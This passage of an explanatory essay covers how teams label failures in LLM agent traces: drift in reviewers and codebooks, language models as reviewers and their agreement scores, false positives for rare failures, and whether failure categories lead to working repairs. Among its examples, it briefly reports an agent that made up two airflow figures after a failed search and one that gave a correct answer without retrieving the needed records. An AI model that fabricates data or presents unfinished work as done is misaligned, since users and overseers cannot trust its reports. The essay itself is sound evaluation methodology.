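6. Before comparing two periods, recode a random sample of the older traces with the current reviewers and codebook.

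The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose reviewers change the verification label on 10 of the 60 fixed traces. If they add it to five and remove it from five, the definition is hard to apply consistently, but the total count is the same. If they add it to nine and remove it from one, their threshold has probably moved, since a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if additions and removals were equally likely. An overall agreement score could be the same in both cases.

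The fixed set also becomes outdated because it can't contain failures that appeared after it was assembled. The team should add a few recent traces each time and report results for the original ones separately. A growing residual category is another warning that the old cases no longer represent the new ones.

A mapping from old categories to new ones lets the team convert old counts after a merger, but not after a split or a redrawn boundary such as the one between MAST's verification modes. In those cases, the mapping should point to recoded examples.

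### A rise from 10% to 18%

Suppose the team in the opening example attempted 1,000 runs in January and another 1,000 in July, and 300 failed each time. Reviewers gave the verification label to 30 of the failed runs in January and 54 in July. Between those months, a new reviewer joined and the team replaced version 3 of the codebook with version 4. The July reviewers recode all 300 failed January traces twice, once with each version. Each row of the table differs from the previous one in one respect.

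| Traces | Reviewers | Codebook | Runs with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | Version 3 | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| January | July | Version 3 | 33 of 300 (11%) |
| January | July | Version 4 | 42 of 300 (14%) |
| July | July | Version 4 | 54 of 300 (18%) |

Of the eight-percentage-point rise, the reviewers account for one point and the new definition for three. The other four come from the agents, their tasks or chance.

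The original rise of eight points has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 13, so it looked like a real change. The remaining four points have an interval of about −2 to 10, so chance could plausibly explain them. The team can no longer be sure that the agents got worse, and it would need about four times as many traces in each period to establish a difference of that size.

The recoded sample has to include January traces that originally had other labels, as well as the 30 that already had this one. Suppose recoding raised the January figure from 10% to 14% because reviewers added the label to 15 traces and removed it from 3. Someone who reread only the original 30 to save time would find the three removals and none of the additions. The January figure would fall to 9%, and the team would conclude that the agents had deteriorated even more than the chart suggested.

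It is best for the reviewers to do the recoding with version 3 before they see version 4, because people can't easily forget a new definition. If they have already seen it, the team can skip that row and attribute the four points to the reviewers and the definition together, which is enough to compare the periods fairly.

The split also depends partly on which traces the team recodes. If the July agents often run tests and ignore the results, a definition that newly covers this will add more labels in July than in January. Recoding some July traces with version 3 would reveal this difference. The new definition might then explain more than three points of the rise, despite its small effect on the old traces.

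## Language models as reviewers

Recoding hundreds of old traces by hand whenever a codebook changes is slow, so many teams give part of the reading to a language model. The model receives the codebook, a few labelled examples and one complete trace. For each category, it answers yes or no and gives a step number and a quotation as evidence. A short program can then check that the quotation appears in the trace and reject the label if it doesn't. A label with a real quotation can still be wrong, but a person can check it by reading one passage instead of the whole trace.

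### From o1 to newer models

Cemri and colleagues built a reviewer of this kind for MAST in 2025. They gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions of the failure modes and compared its answers with the human labels on the five traces from their third round. Kappa was 0.58, and it rose to 0.77 when they added examples of the failure modes to the prompt. They then used the model to label the rest of their traces.

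The published scores are consistent with 85 yes/no answers, one for each of the 17 failure modes then on the list in each of five traces. The counts below reproduce those scores almost exactly.

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people and model both reported | 8 | 10 |
| Failures that only people reported | 5 | 3 |
| Failures that only the model reported | 4 | 2 |
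| Both answered no | 68 | 70 |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The examples therefore removed four of the nine errors. The 95% interval for the 0.77 is roughly 0.57 to 0.97, and the true uncertainty is larger because answers about the same trace aren't independent. People had found only 13 failures across 17 modes, so at least four modes never occurred, and the test couldn't show whether o1 would recognise them.

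In *Ask Your Advisor*, a model reviewer and a human check agreed on the primary MAST label in 35 of 40 runs (87.5%). The paper compares this with o1's 94% accuracy, but that figure counts every yes/no answer, and a reviewer who always answered no would have scored 85%. Picking the same label out of 14 is harder, so the 87.5% is probably better than it looks next to the 94%. However, with 40 runs, the confidence interval for the 87.5% is wide, from about 74% to 95%.

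Results on other taxonomies are less encouraging. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two separate three-person panels labelled 182 failed runs and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.51 against the panels' combined labels after 14 rounds of prompt tuning. The researchers apparently tuned the prompt on the same runs they scored it on, so the model would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

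*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a stricter test because the reviewer also has to identify the span where each error occurs. A span is one unit of recorded activity, such as a model call or a tool call. *TRAIL* records the category, location, supporting evidence and level of impact of every error. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of only 11% for category and location.

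Madvil and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on the same traces in two ways. In one, the model read the whole trace in a single pass. In the other, it scored each span separately on questions such as whether the output followed the instructions, and another model call converted the low scores into TRAIL's categories. The category score is F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the reviewer reports.

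| | Research traces, single pass | Research traces, span by span | Coding traces, single pass | Coding traces, span by span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category (F1) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Location | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Category and location together | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

The improvement is very large, but Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, whose method they were testing. Their location score is the share of flagged spans that contain a labelled error, so it doesn't fall when the reviewer misses errors. Across TRAIL, 575 of 1,987 spans contain an error, so flagging spans at random would score about 0.29. The single-pass result on research traces may therefore be no better than chance. The 0.07 on coding traces is far below chance, perhaps because the model had trouble copying the long codes that identify the spans.

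Reading span by span also misses some failures. In one trace, an agent searched for two airflow figures in a YouTube video, then invented them. Reading each span separately caught the invented figures and a badly formatted tool call, but missed the poor search and the repeated failed attempts, which are visible only across several spans. A team using this method for MAST would also have to read the whole trace to find "step repetition".

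Giving the reviewing model better tools doesn't always help. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), running GPT-5.4 inside the coding agent Claude Code raised its F1 for finding error spans from 34% to 38%, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 31% to 29%. Even with the tools, GPT-5.4 identified the first error correctly in only 17.5% of traces. Stronger models have come out since and may well do better, but a team would have to test them on its own categories to know.

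### When models agree with each other

Some studies use a second model to check the first. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to label failures in six kinds of task.

| Task | Failure modes | Kappa for failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 9 | 0.23 |
| Text adventures | 6 | 0.30 |
| Household tasks | 9 | 0.40 |
| Group travel planning | 4 | 0.43 |
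| Science experiments | 15 | 0.53 |
| Web shopping | 7 | 0.64 |

Huang and colleagues describe agreement between the models as generally high and attribute the two lowest scores to more complex lists of failure modes. The number of modes can't explain those scores, since the science tasks have the most modes but the second-highest kappa.

The scores probably overstate how well the models would agree from scratch, because both started from the same draft, written by a rule-based program. The kappa also covers only failures that both models considered central to the run and placed at largely overlapping steps. A human expert settled the models' conflicts over central failures, but the procedure doesn't describe a similar check for cases where they agreed.

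*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relied even more on agreement between models, which decided about three-quarters of its labels. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each chose the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All valid answers matched in 766 runs (51%), and two of three matched in another 346 (23%). People reviewed the remaining 384.

Such a vote is less reliable when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models picks the right step in 70% of runs and otherwise picks one of 25 wrong steps at random. If their mistakes were independent, two or more would agree on the same wrong step in only about 1% of runs. But if 15% of runs contained a misleading step that all three picked, such as a prominent error message long after the real cause, the vote would be unanimous and wrong in those runs, even though each model could still be right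 70% of the time overall.

In the login run, for example, all three models might choose the rejected login because "Invalid credentials" stands out most in the trace. Models can also share a mistake because they read the same vague definition, lack the same message, or learned from similar text. The reviewer in *Ask Your Advisor* belonged to the same model family as the advisor in the runs it judged, so the researchers checked its labels by hand.

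Human reviewers can also overlook the role of the software around the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a search of logs from 58 Magentic-One runs whose failures human experts had already labelled. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the directing agent. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written, and the experts had blamed an agent other than the directing one for 21 of these. Some of those labels may still be right, since another agent could have made a serious mistake earlier in the run. But the experts had to name a responsible agent, so even perfect agreement among them would not have revealed the software's role.

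### Four ways to combine models and people

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used one model and no human reviewers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, had a model draft the labels and people make the final decision. Jin and colleagues had models vote on the labels and sent only split votes to people. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of what agents lose by having to coordinate, had people and a model label the same runs separately. All four studies report some form of agreement, but the figures measure different things.

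| Design | Study | What the agreement figure compares | Had the reviewers seen a draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | The model's step and an older human label | No |
| Model drafts, people decide | Zhao and colleagues | Two people | Yes, both saw the same one |
| Models vote, people settle splits | Jin and colleagues | Three models | No, the models chose separately |
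| People and model code separately | *The Collaboration Tax* | The model and the majority of four experts | No |

For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Claude alone filled in 96 records of 38 fields each, using a four-page protocol and one finished example. The study reports no measure of agreement between human reviewers. The only comparison with outside human labels is for the step where the run went wrong. Across 88 runs, Claude's choice was within one step of the human label 59% of the time (66% in short runs and 45% in long ones). Random choices would be that close about 31% of the time in a typical short run and 9% in a typical long one, so Claude's choices clearly reflected information in the traces. The comparison doesn't test the other fields, including the kind of error, which the researchers consider the hardest to label.

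Zhao and colleagues studied agents that work through the command line. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, then two people reviewed each of the 1,184 failed runs and decided the final labels. Kappa between the two people ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label.

Those scores don't show how well the same people would have agreed without the draft. If two careless reviewers each changed a random tenth of the draft's labels without reading anything, they would agree on 81% of cases and reach a kappa of 0.77, assuming five equally common categories. Zhao and colleagues' reviewers had to read the full traces, so they were surely more careful, but their kappa doesn't prove it. It would help to know how many draft labels the reviewers changed, and how often both made the same change.

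People tend to stay close to a suggestion they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (Goruslu, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from a software company that used AI to help classify its defects. In a joint review with the original labels in view, Goruslu and senior managers confirmed 91% of the failure types and 88% of the origins. A manager who had not helped develop the categories then classified 55 of the same 71 defects without seeing the labels, and matched 85% of the failure types (kappa 0.84) and 80% of the origins (kappa 0.76).

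Anchoring would explain the gap of six to eight points, but so could chance or the change of reviewer. More strikingly, AI had inferred the origins of 121 of the study's 374 defects from their descriptions, and Goruslu checked these origins and found all of them correct. They may be, but the manager, who checked a sample of the same 374 defects blind, disagreed with one origin in five, so Goruslu's check is worth repeating blind.

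A draft can still help by pointing a reviewer to evidence deep in a long trace or to a second category that a tired person would overlook. To measure the anchoring without giving up drafts, the team can hide the draft for a random tenth of the traces. If reviewers choose the drafted label much less often when they can't see it, the draft is influencing them.

**Having models vote and people resolve disagreements** saves the most human work for its level of checking, but people see only the runs on which the models disagreed, so they can't tell how often the models agree on a wrong label. Jin and colleagues could have estimated this by adding, say, 50 of the 766 unanimous runs to the human review without identifying them as unanimous. Even if reviewers had found no mistakes in those 50, up to about 6% of the unanimous labels could still have been wrong.

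**People and model code separately.** Four experts labelled 100 runs for *The Collaboration Tax* without knowing the model reviewer's labels. Kappa between the model and the experts' majority was 0.71, 0.67, 0.73 and 0.51 on the taxonomy's four dimensions. This is the clearest of the four designs because neither side could copy the other. But the researchers chose the runs so that both answers occurred on every dimension, which usually raises kappa compared with a random sample.

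### Human-model and human-human agreement

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* reports agreement between people separately from agreement between a person and a model. One person labelled all the failures, and DeepSeek-V3.1 also reviewed them, using the majority of three answers. A second person then labelled a sample without seeing the earlier labels or model output.

| Label and comparison | Kappa, GitHub cases | Kappa, cases from the literature |
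|---|---|---|
| Failure type, person and model | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Failure type, two people | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Source of the failure, two people | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of the workflow, two people | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Agent's ability, two people | 0.67 | 0.63 |

If the study had reported only the 0.81, readers might have overestimated how consistently people apply its 65 failure types. The results also don't establish that the model is a better reviewer than the second person. The researchers used language models' suggestions as candidate labels, so the first person's labels may not have been fully independent of the model. The person-model figures also cover the whole dataset, while the two people had only 150 GitHub cases and 80 from the literature in common.

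Agreement between human reviewers is a better guide to whether the codebook is clear than agreement between a person and a model. High agreement with a model can mean that the prompt reproduces one person's habits. That may be all a small team wants, but another person could still count the failures differently.

### How false positives distort a rare category

Even a fairly accurate reviewer can get the count of a rare failure badly wrong. In the MAST test with examples, o1 found 10 of the 13 failures and wrongly reported 2 among the 72 cases where people had answered no. Rounded, that means it finds 80% of real failures and reports a false one in 3% of the remaining cases. Here is what those rates would do to counts from 1,000 failed runs:

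| Runs that really have the failure | Found | False positives | Model's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 24 | 184 |
| 20 | 16 | 29 | 45 |
| 10 | 8 | 30 | 38 |

The model's misses and false positives nearly cancel out for the common failure, but its count for the rarest one is almost four times the true number, and about four in five reported cases are false. The model's count also understates progress. If a repair cut a failure from 20 runs to 10, the count would fall only from 45 to 38.

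A team that knows both error rates can correct the count:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (share of real failures found − false-positive rate)

For the rarest failure, this gives (0.038 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 1%, which is correct. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. A team that assumed a 2% rate would estimate 23 real cases instead of 10, and one that assumed 3.8% would estimate none. The MAST test can't measure the rate precisely enough, because 2 errors in 72 are compatible with anything from under 1% to almost 10%. A team would need about 1,100 traces without the failure to measure a 3% rate to within one percentage point.

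For rare failures, having people read the 38 reported runs takes much less work. They would find 8 real failures, and dividing by the 80% of real failures that the model reports gives an estimate of 10. To limit anchoring, the team can mix in runs that the model didn't report and hide its labels.

The error rates also have to be specific to each category. A false-positive rate of 3% across the 200 or so traces in MAST's April 2025 data would have produced about six false labels for "ignored other agent's input", but the data contain only one label for that mode. Its rate must have been lower, and the rate for some other modes may have been higher. If the rate for "information withholding" was 3%, more than half of its ten labels could be false.

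A team can easily check a reviewing model for false positives in some categories by giving it runs with a single agent. *Ask Your Advisor* points out that several of MAST's modes can occur only if agents communicate, so any "information withholding" label the model gives these runs is certainly wrong. The false-positive rate may differ in runs with several agents, but a bad result on single-agent runs is reason enough to rewrite the prompt.

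### A working procedure

The following steps would let a small team use a model without relying on it blindly.

1. Have two people independently label about 150 traces without seeing any model output, then settle their disagreements. Include extra cases of rare failures. Use 50 of the traces to write the prompt and keep the other 100 for testing.
2. Run the model on the 100 test traces. For each category, record the four counts of yes and no answers, and compare the model's agreement with people to the agreement between the two people.
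3. Let the model label the categories where those two scores are close and false positives are few compared with the expected number of real cases.
4. Reserve the other categories for people. These will probably include rare but serious failures, as well as judgements that require knowledge from outside the trace, such as whether a travel plan is realistic. The model can still suggest cases for people to read.
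5. Every month, have a person label a random sample of new runs without seeing the model's answers. Include runs in which the model found nothing and, if several models vote, runs on which they all agreed.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model, prompt, codebook or trace format changes, and store the exact model version and prompt with every label.

The retest is necessary even for changes that look like improvements. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a kappa of 0.48 on "agent timeout" with the original short description. When the researchers tried longer instructions that ranked timeouts above the categories about content, the model never chose "agent timeout", and kappa was zero. A score for the whole codebook could easily have hidden this difference.

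Goruslu's company moved from GPT-4o to successive versions of Claude Sonnet during its project and didn't record which model version produced each label. Goruslu noticed no major differences in quality, but nobody can now test whether a change in the defect counts came from a change of model. A team should run the old and new models on the same few hundred recent traces before switching, because the provider may later withdraw the old one.

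## Whether the categories lead to fixes

A category guides repair if knowing it changes what a developer does and that change works better than a repair chosen without it. Agreement scores don't measure either condition. If a team would rewrite the phone agent's instructions whichever label the login run received, the label makes no difference. The labels also don't help if they lead to different changes but a developer who never saw them would have fixed just as many runs.

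### IBM's pilot

ODC's designers wanted the mix of defect types to show which stage of development was weak. Chillarege and colleagues illustrated this by dividing one software component's history into four periods and classifying a sample of defects from each. In the last period, roughly the system test, the number of defects almost doubled and function defects rose to almost half of the total. The share of function defects pointed to a new review of the design, whereas a manager who saw only the rising total might have ordered more testing.

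So the categories could have changed the decision, but it is unknown whether the new decision would have worked better. The researchers analysed the component in hindsight, choosing it because they knew its development had gone badly, and nobody carried out the design review to see if defects fell.

Two other cases in the same paper concern triggers, the conditions that bring a defect to the surface. In the first, boundary conditions were the main trigger for one kind of memory error in the MVS operating system, and timing triggered only 12.4% of these errors. Many people at IBM had believed timing was the main trigger, which made testing on varied hardware the obvious remedy. Inspecting the code for boundary conditions now looked like a better use of the money. In the second case, a design review had found no interface defects connected with compatibility between products. The reviewers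 turned out to lack experience with the other products, so the team held a second review. Here the classification did change what people did, though Chillarege and colleagues don't give the results of the second review.

### Repairs to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev, a simulated software company in which the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive too early. The first repair clarified the roles, so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the checking agents to look for edge cases. The second added a check against the goals of the task and let the agents repeat their work until the chief technology officer approved it. Success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with the first repair and to 40.6% with the second.

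Those percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 solved tasks. Even if the 13 included all of the original 8, five gains and no losses would be weak evidence, because five changes would all go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the gains were only 0.7 and 1.9 points.

The researchers also tested two repairs to AG2's mathematics agents on 200 problems, with six repetitions. With GPT-4, a better prompt raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, but a new division of roles made no clear difference. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy by almost five points, so the best repair depended on the model as well as the failure.

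Developers probably didn't need MAST to choose these repairs. A developer who had read about the product officer's early exits could have thought of the first one without a list of 14 failure modes. They would have been unlikely to choose it from the overall counts, since "disobey role specification" made up only 0.5% of labels across all the systems, though some early exits may have been labeled "premature termination" (7.8%). Cemri and colleagues didn't compare their choices with those of developers who had the same traces but no taxonomy. They also found that failures fell across the different modes after both repairs, which looks more like a general improvement than a fix for a specific failure mode.

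*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. In its method, a language model groups an agent's errors into categories and then writes guidance for the agent's prompt. When the researchers skipped the grouping and supplied ten failed traces directly, results got worse, though less so on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The version with categories presumably used more than ten failures, so some of its advantage may have come from the additional examples.

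### Three models, three recommended fixes

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 traces of agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. They recommended a different repair for each model:

| Model | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed run | Recommended repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | Require evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before the agent can finish |
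| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | Let software outside the model decide when the run ends |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | Keep the agent's history clean and catch errors early |

The most useful part of the study is its comparison of failed and successful runs. More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained step repetition, because an agent may reasonably query the same measurement several times to check whether a service is recovering. A team that looked only at failures might have spent a lot of effort suppressing this harmless behavior.

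"Incorrect verification" showed the opposite pattern and was much more common in Gemini's failed runs. But that is partly because an agent that checks its answer and then submits a wrong one has, almost by definition, checked it incorrectly. Difficult faults could also make an agent both verify badly and fail. Sebin and colleagues are also inconsistent about this category, calling it fatal in one part of the article and recoverable in another.

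They did not test the recommended repairs. They argue for structural changes over prompt changes by contrasting an improvement of 15.6% with one of 53%. The 53% figure comes from a blog post in which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced a redundant agent in a small team, added a missing one and gave the agents better memory. The 15.6 is the ChatDev gain in percentage points, and it also came from a structural change. As a relative gain, it is about 62%, so if the 53% is also relative, as the wording suggests, the contrast disappears.

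### SymFail's repair experiment

*Repair or Resample?* describes a direct test of repairs on all 536 failed web runs in SymFail. Each category has its own repair request:

| Category | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation | Find an alternative that respects the constraint |
| Repeated or stalled progress | Take an action that makes progress |
| Unresolved runtime condition | Resolve the problem before continuing |
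| Plan–action–outcome inconsistency | Make a decision that removes the inconsistency |

The researchers' software had recorded every response from the models and tools. To repair a run, it restarted the agents and replayed the recorded responses up to a chosen step, so that they reached that step with the same history. It then added a repair instruction and let the run continue with new responses. The researchers compared this method with several alternatives, all using the same model.

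| Method | Attempts allowed | Runs repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction based on symptoms, at a suspicious step | 1 | 108 | 20.15% |
| Plain rerun from the start | Up to 3 | 37 | 6.90% |
| Rerun with a request to reflect on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 23 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with generic criticism | Up to 3 | 20 | 3.73% |
| Generic instruction at a random step | 1 | 20 | 3.73% |
| Generic instruction at the last step | 1 | 7 | 1.31% |

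Plain reruns are a necessary control because an agent may succeed on a second try without any repair. The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. With results this unstable, a team that changes a prompt and reruns its failures will nearly always see some successes.

A rerun can even pass when the agents haven't done the task properly. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. They never obtained the weather records, but in one rerun they gave the correct answer, 30%, while admitting that they had relied on general historical patterns.

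The control should come from the same category as the repaired runs. Plain reruns rescued 12 of 125 runs whose primary category was a constraint violation and 3 of 69 whose primary category was repetition. These numbers are small, but if the difference is real, a useless repair would appear to work more often on constraint violations than on repetition.

The 6.90% may understate what reruns can do. Each unrepaired run should have had three attempts, for a total of more than 1,500 reruns, but the published counts add up to only 1,021 API calls. Either the counts are incomplete or many reruns stopped before an agent did anything. The rerun prompt also called for only the final answer and a short note on what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged agents from browsing.

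Fixed rules flagged possible symptoms, a language model confirmed or rejected them, and the software intervened at the first step with a high enough score. The annotators' labels, which were least consistent for repetition, played no part in choosing that step, so the experiment can't show whether they would have led to good repairs.

No condition varied only the category. The best method had a carefully chosen step, symptom names and evidence from the trace, while the random-step and last-step controls had none of these. The published instruction template is also identical for all four categories except for the symptom names and evidence that the software inserts. An agent that learned which page had returned an error may not have needed the category name.

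### Testing the category by itself

Qi and colleagues isolated how one of these ingredients, the choice of critical step, affects success. They gave the same hint generator the steps chosen by two different methods and kept everything else the same. A similar test for categories would keep the step and the evidence fixed and give the agent an instruction for the right category, a wrong category or no category. It would need about 900 failures per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the repair rate from 15% to 20%, though probably fewer if every failure were tested under all three conditions.

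*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses failure categories to select repairs for agents that answer questions by searching documents. A language model first checks whether the answer was right but badly formatted. If so, the repair is to rewrite it. Otherwise, the model checks whether the agent had found enough evidence. If it had, the repair is to reason again from the same evidence. If it hadn't, the model checks whether the search query was sensible, and the result determines whether to reword the query and fetch more documents or to plan the search afresh.

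Across six combinations of agent and model, this method repaired 12% to 23% of failures, compared with 7% to 17% for a rerun. The comparison doesn't show how much the category contributed, because the method also located the step where the failure began and kept the work before it, while a rerun started from scratch. Each category also corresponds to one component of a fairly simple system, and that correspondence is much harder to set up for a team of agents that write software.

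Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* They finalized the failure labels and the matching repairs before looking at any outcomes, then replayed the failures with the matching repair and with the others. They left out a mathematics benchmark because an independent judge could not reproduce its labels.

| Failure | Matching repair | Gain over the average of the other repairs, in points (95% interval) |
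|---|---|---|
| Execution | Better software around the agent, such as error messages and retries | 9.6 (4.8 to 13.9) |
| Capability, such as missing knowledge | A stronger model | 64.5 (58.7 to 70.2) |
| Procedure | Written instructions for the task | 3.8 (−5.7 to 14.5) |

Two of the three fixes matched to a failure type did better than the average alternative. But a stronger model repaired the most runs for every type of failure, so a developer who ignored the labels and always switched models would have repaired more runs than one who followed them. The labels become useful when a team wants to keep its model. Without a model change, better software repaired 33.5% of execution failures, compared with 18.4% for the next best option.

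Choosing a repair separately for each task did not beat a simple fixed set-up. However, a pilot of 20 labelled tasks was enough to choose a model for each benchmark, which gave better results at lower cost than always using the stronger model. For some decisions, a team may therefore learn more by trying two candidate repairs on 20 tasks than by categorising 200 failures.

A correct diagnosis can also fail to help because the agent can't act on it. In *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026), an agent solved 53 simulated household tasks without a recovery prompt and 52 with one. Its invalid actions rose from 1.7 to 2.5 per run because many of the commands it tried in response to the prompt were impossible at that moment. When the researchers combined the prompt with a narrower choice of commands, success rose from about 40% to 82%.

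Agents may also ignore advice, which was the most common reason for non-recovery (37% of cases) in *Wink* (2026), a study of automatic corrections for coding agents. Infinite loops made up 39% of the recoveries, though this may be because loops were common, not because they are the easiest problem to fix.

### Reliable labels without causes

Hospitals have been classifying incidents, and struggling to learn from them, for much longer. Thomas, Schultz and colleagues (2011), in *Mapping the limits of safety reporting systems in health care*, examined 487 Australian reports of staff mixing up patients. They could classify every report by what happened, such as giving a drug to the wrong person, and could tell how staff had discovered the mistake in 59.1% of them. Only 52 reports (10.7%) contained enough information to classify the specific cause.

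The researchers had selected reports with complete entries in the main database fields, so careless form-filling doesn't explain the gap. The form mostly collected a description of events. "Drug given to the wrong patient" is easy to recognise from that, but the nurse might have misread a wristband, followed a bad local rule or picked up the wrong chart out of habit. Each cause needs a different response, and two coders could agree on the incident type without learning the cause.

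Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, studied 300 full investigations of serious incidents, which averaged more than 21 pages. Agreement on the main type of incident was high (kappa 0.95). Yet 23% of the investigations named no contributing factor, and 47% of the classifications of contributing factors concerned the people involved, such as their decisions or communication. Only 6% of the classifications of recommendations were "strong", while 51% were "medium" and 43% "weak".

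A strong recommendation changes the system so that safety depends less on people's behaviour. One example was an electronic form that lets only senior doctors change the criteria for an emergency call. Recommendations to provide training or share lessons count as weak. Bowditch and colleagues argue that a focus on individuals leads to weak recommendations. This is plausible, but they compared totals and did not check whether the investigations that blamed individuals were also the ones with weak recommendations. The strength ratings are also based on how well a recommendation should work, not on whether it did.

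The kappa of 0.95 shows excellent agreement, but it came from 40 investigations and covered only the incident type. A hospital would use the factors and recommendations in each report to decide what to change, and a single researcher coded those, with weekly discussions of unclear cases.

An agent's trace usually contains more detail than an incident report, and developers can replay it, whereas hospitals can't replay an incident. But the same gap can appear. Reviewers may all agree that an agent repeated a step, while the trace doesn't show whether the earlier result was still in the agent's working context. A software check that blocks duplicate bookings resembles a strong recommendation, because it works even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions. Adding another line to the prompt, which is a tempting response to every failure, is the closest equivalent of staff training.

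Surface labels can sometimes guide repair, however. Jin and colleagues sorted failures by whether the trace contained a visible error signal. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, feeding errors back to the agent and letting it retry fixed 77% of the failures with a signal and 1% of those without. Nearly all the fixed runs had originally broken the answer format rules, so the symptom was practically the cause. On spreadsheet tasks, the rates were much closer, at 21.5% and 17.4%, because fixing one visible error rarely made the whole workbook correct.

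### Broad categories and the choice of repair

Reviewers tend to agree more on broad categories, but these may cover failures that need different repairs. Cemri and colleagues list possible remedies for each of MAST's three groups, and some remedies appear under more than one group. Self-verification is listed for both system design issues and poor checking, and redesigned conversation patterns for both system design issues and misalignment between agents. A developer who knows only a failure's group therefore still has to make most of the decision about how to fix it.

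A distinction that reviewers apply less reliably can still be worth keeping if it determines which repair the developer uses. In a hypothetical set of 100 failed runs, half fail because an agent withheld information and half because an agent didn't ask. The right repair fixes 60% of the runs it is applied to, and the wrong one fixes 10%. If the two causes share a category, the developer applies the same repair to every run and fixes 35. If they have separate categories, the developer can choose the repair by category and fixes 45, even if reviewers pick the right category only 70% of the time.

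Two reviewers with that accuracy, making independent mistakes, would agree on 58% of the runs, for a kappa of 0.16. That agreement is very poor by the usual standards, yet the separate categories lead to more successful repairs than the merged one. The codebook would still be useless for tracking small changes in the counts. And if the developer can apply both repairs to every run without side effects, nobody needs to distinguish the categories.

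A team can decide how fine the categories should be by writing down, for each one, who would act on it, what that person would do first and how they would know it worked. Two categories with the same entries can probably share a label, and one with several unrelated first actions may need splitting.

| Category | Owner | First action | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information withholding | Developer of the agent that had the information | Make the required details a fixed part of its messages | The details arrive, and the receiving agent uses them |
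| Fail to ask for clarification | Developer of the agent that lacked the information | Require a question before any retry with unchanged inputs | Fewer blind retries, without many needless questions |
| Step repetition | Developer of the software that runs the agents | Return the earlier result when an identical call adds nothing | Duplicates stop, but deliberate monitoring still works |
| Loss of conversation history | Developer of the memory system | Store confirmed actions outside the conversation | The agent can still retrieve them late in a long run |
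| No or incomplete verification | Owner of the task's acceptance tests | Block submission until the required tests have passed | Separate tests that the agent hasn't seen also pass |
| Not enough evidence | Owner of the logs | Record the missing message or tool result | Reviewers can classify the next similar failure |

The first actions are starting points, and a team should replace them with whatever works in its own system. Each check should also compare the results with plain reruns and include some runs that used to succeed, because a new rule can break those.

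For the login failure, a team could collect 40 similar runs and replay each one three ways: unchanged, with a new instruction for the phone agent, and with a new instruction for the supervisor. If 5 succeed unchanged, 24 with the first instruction and 9 with the second, "information withholding" was the more useful label, and the codebook's decision rule should favour it in such cases. If the two instructions work in about the same number of runs, the team can choose the cheaper one without settling the label.
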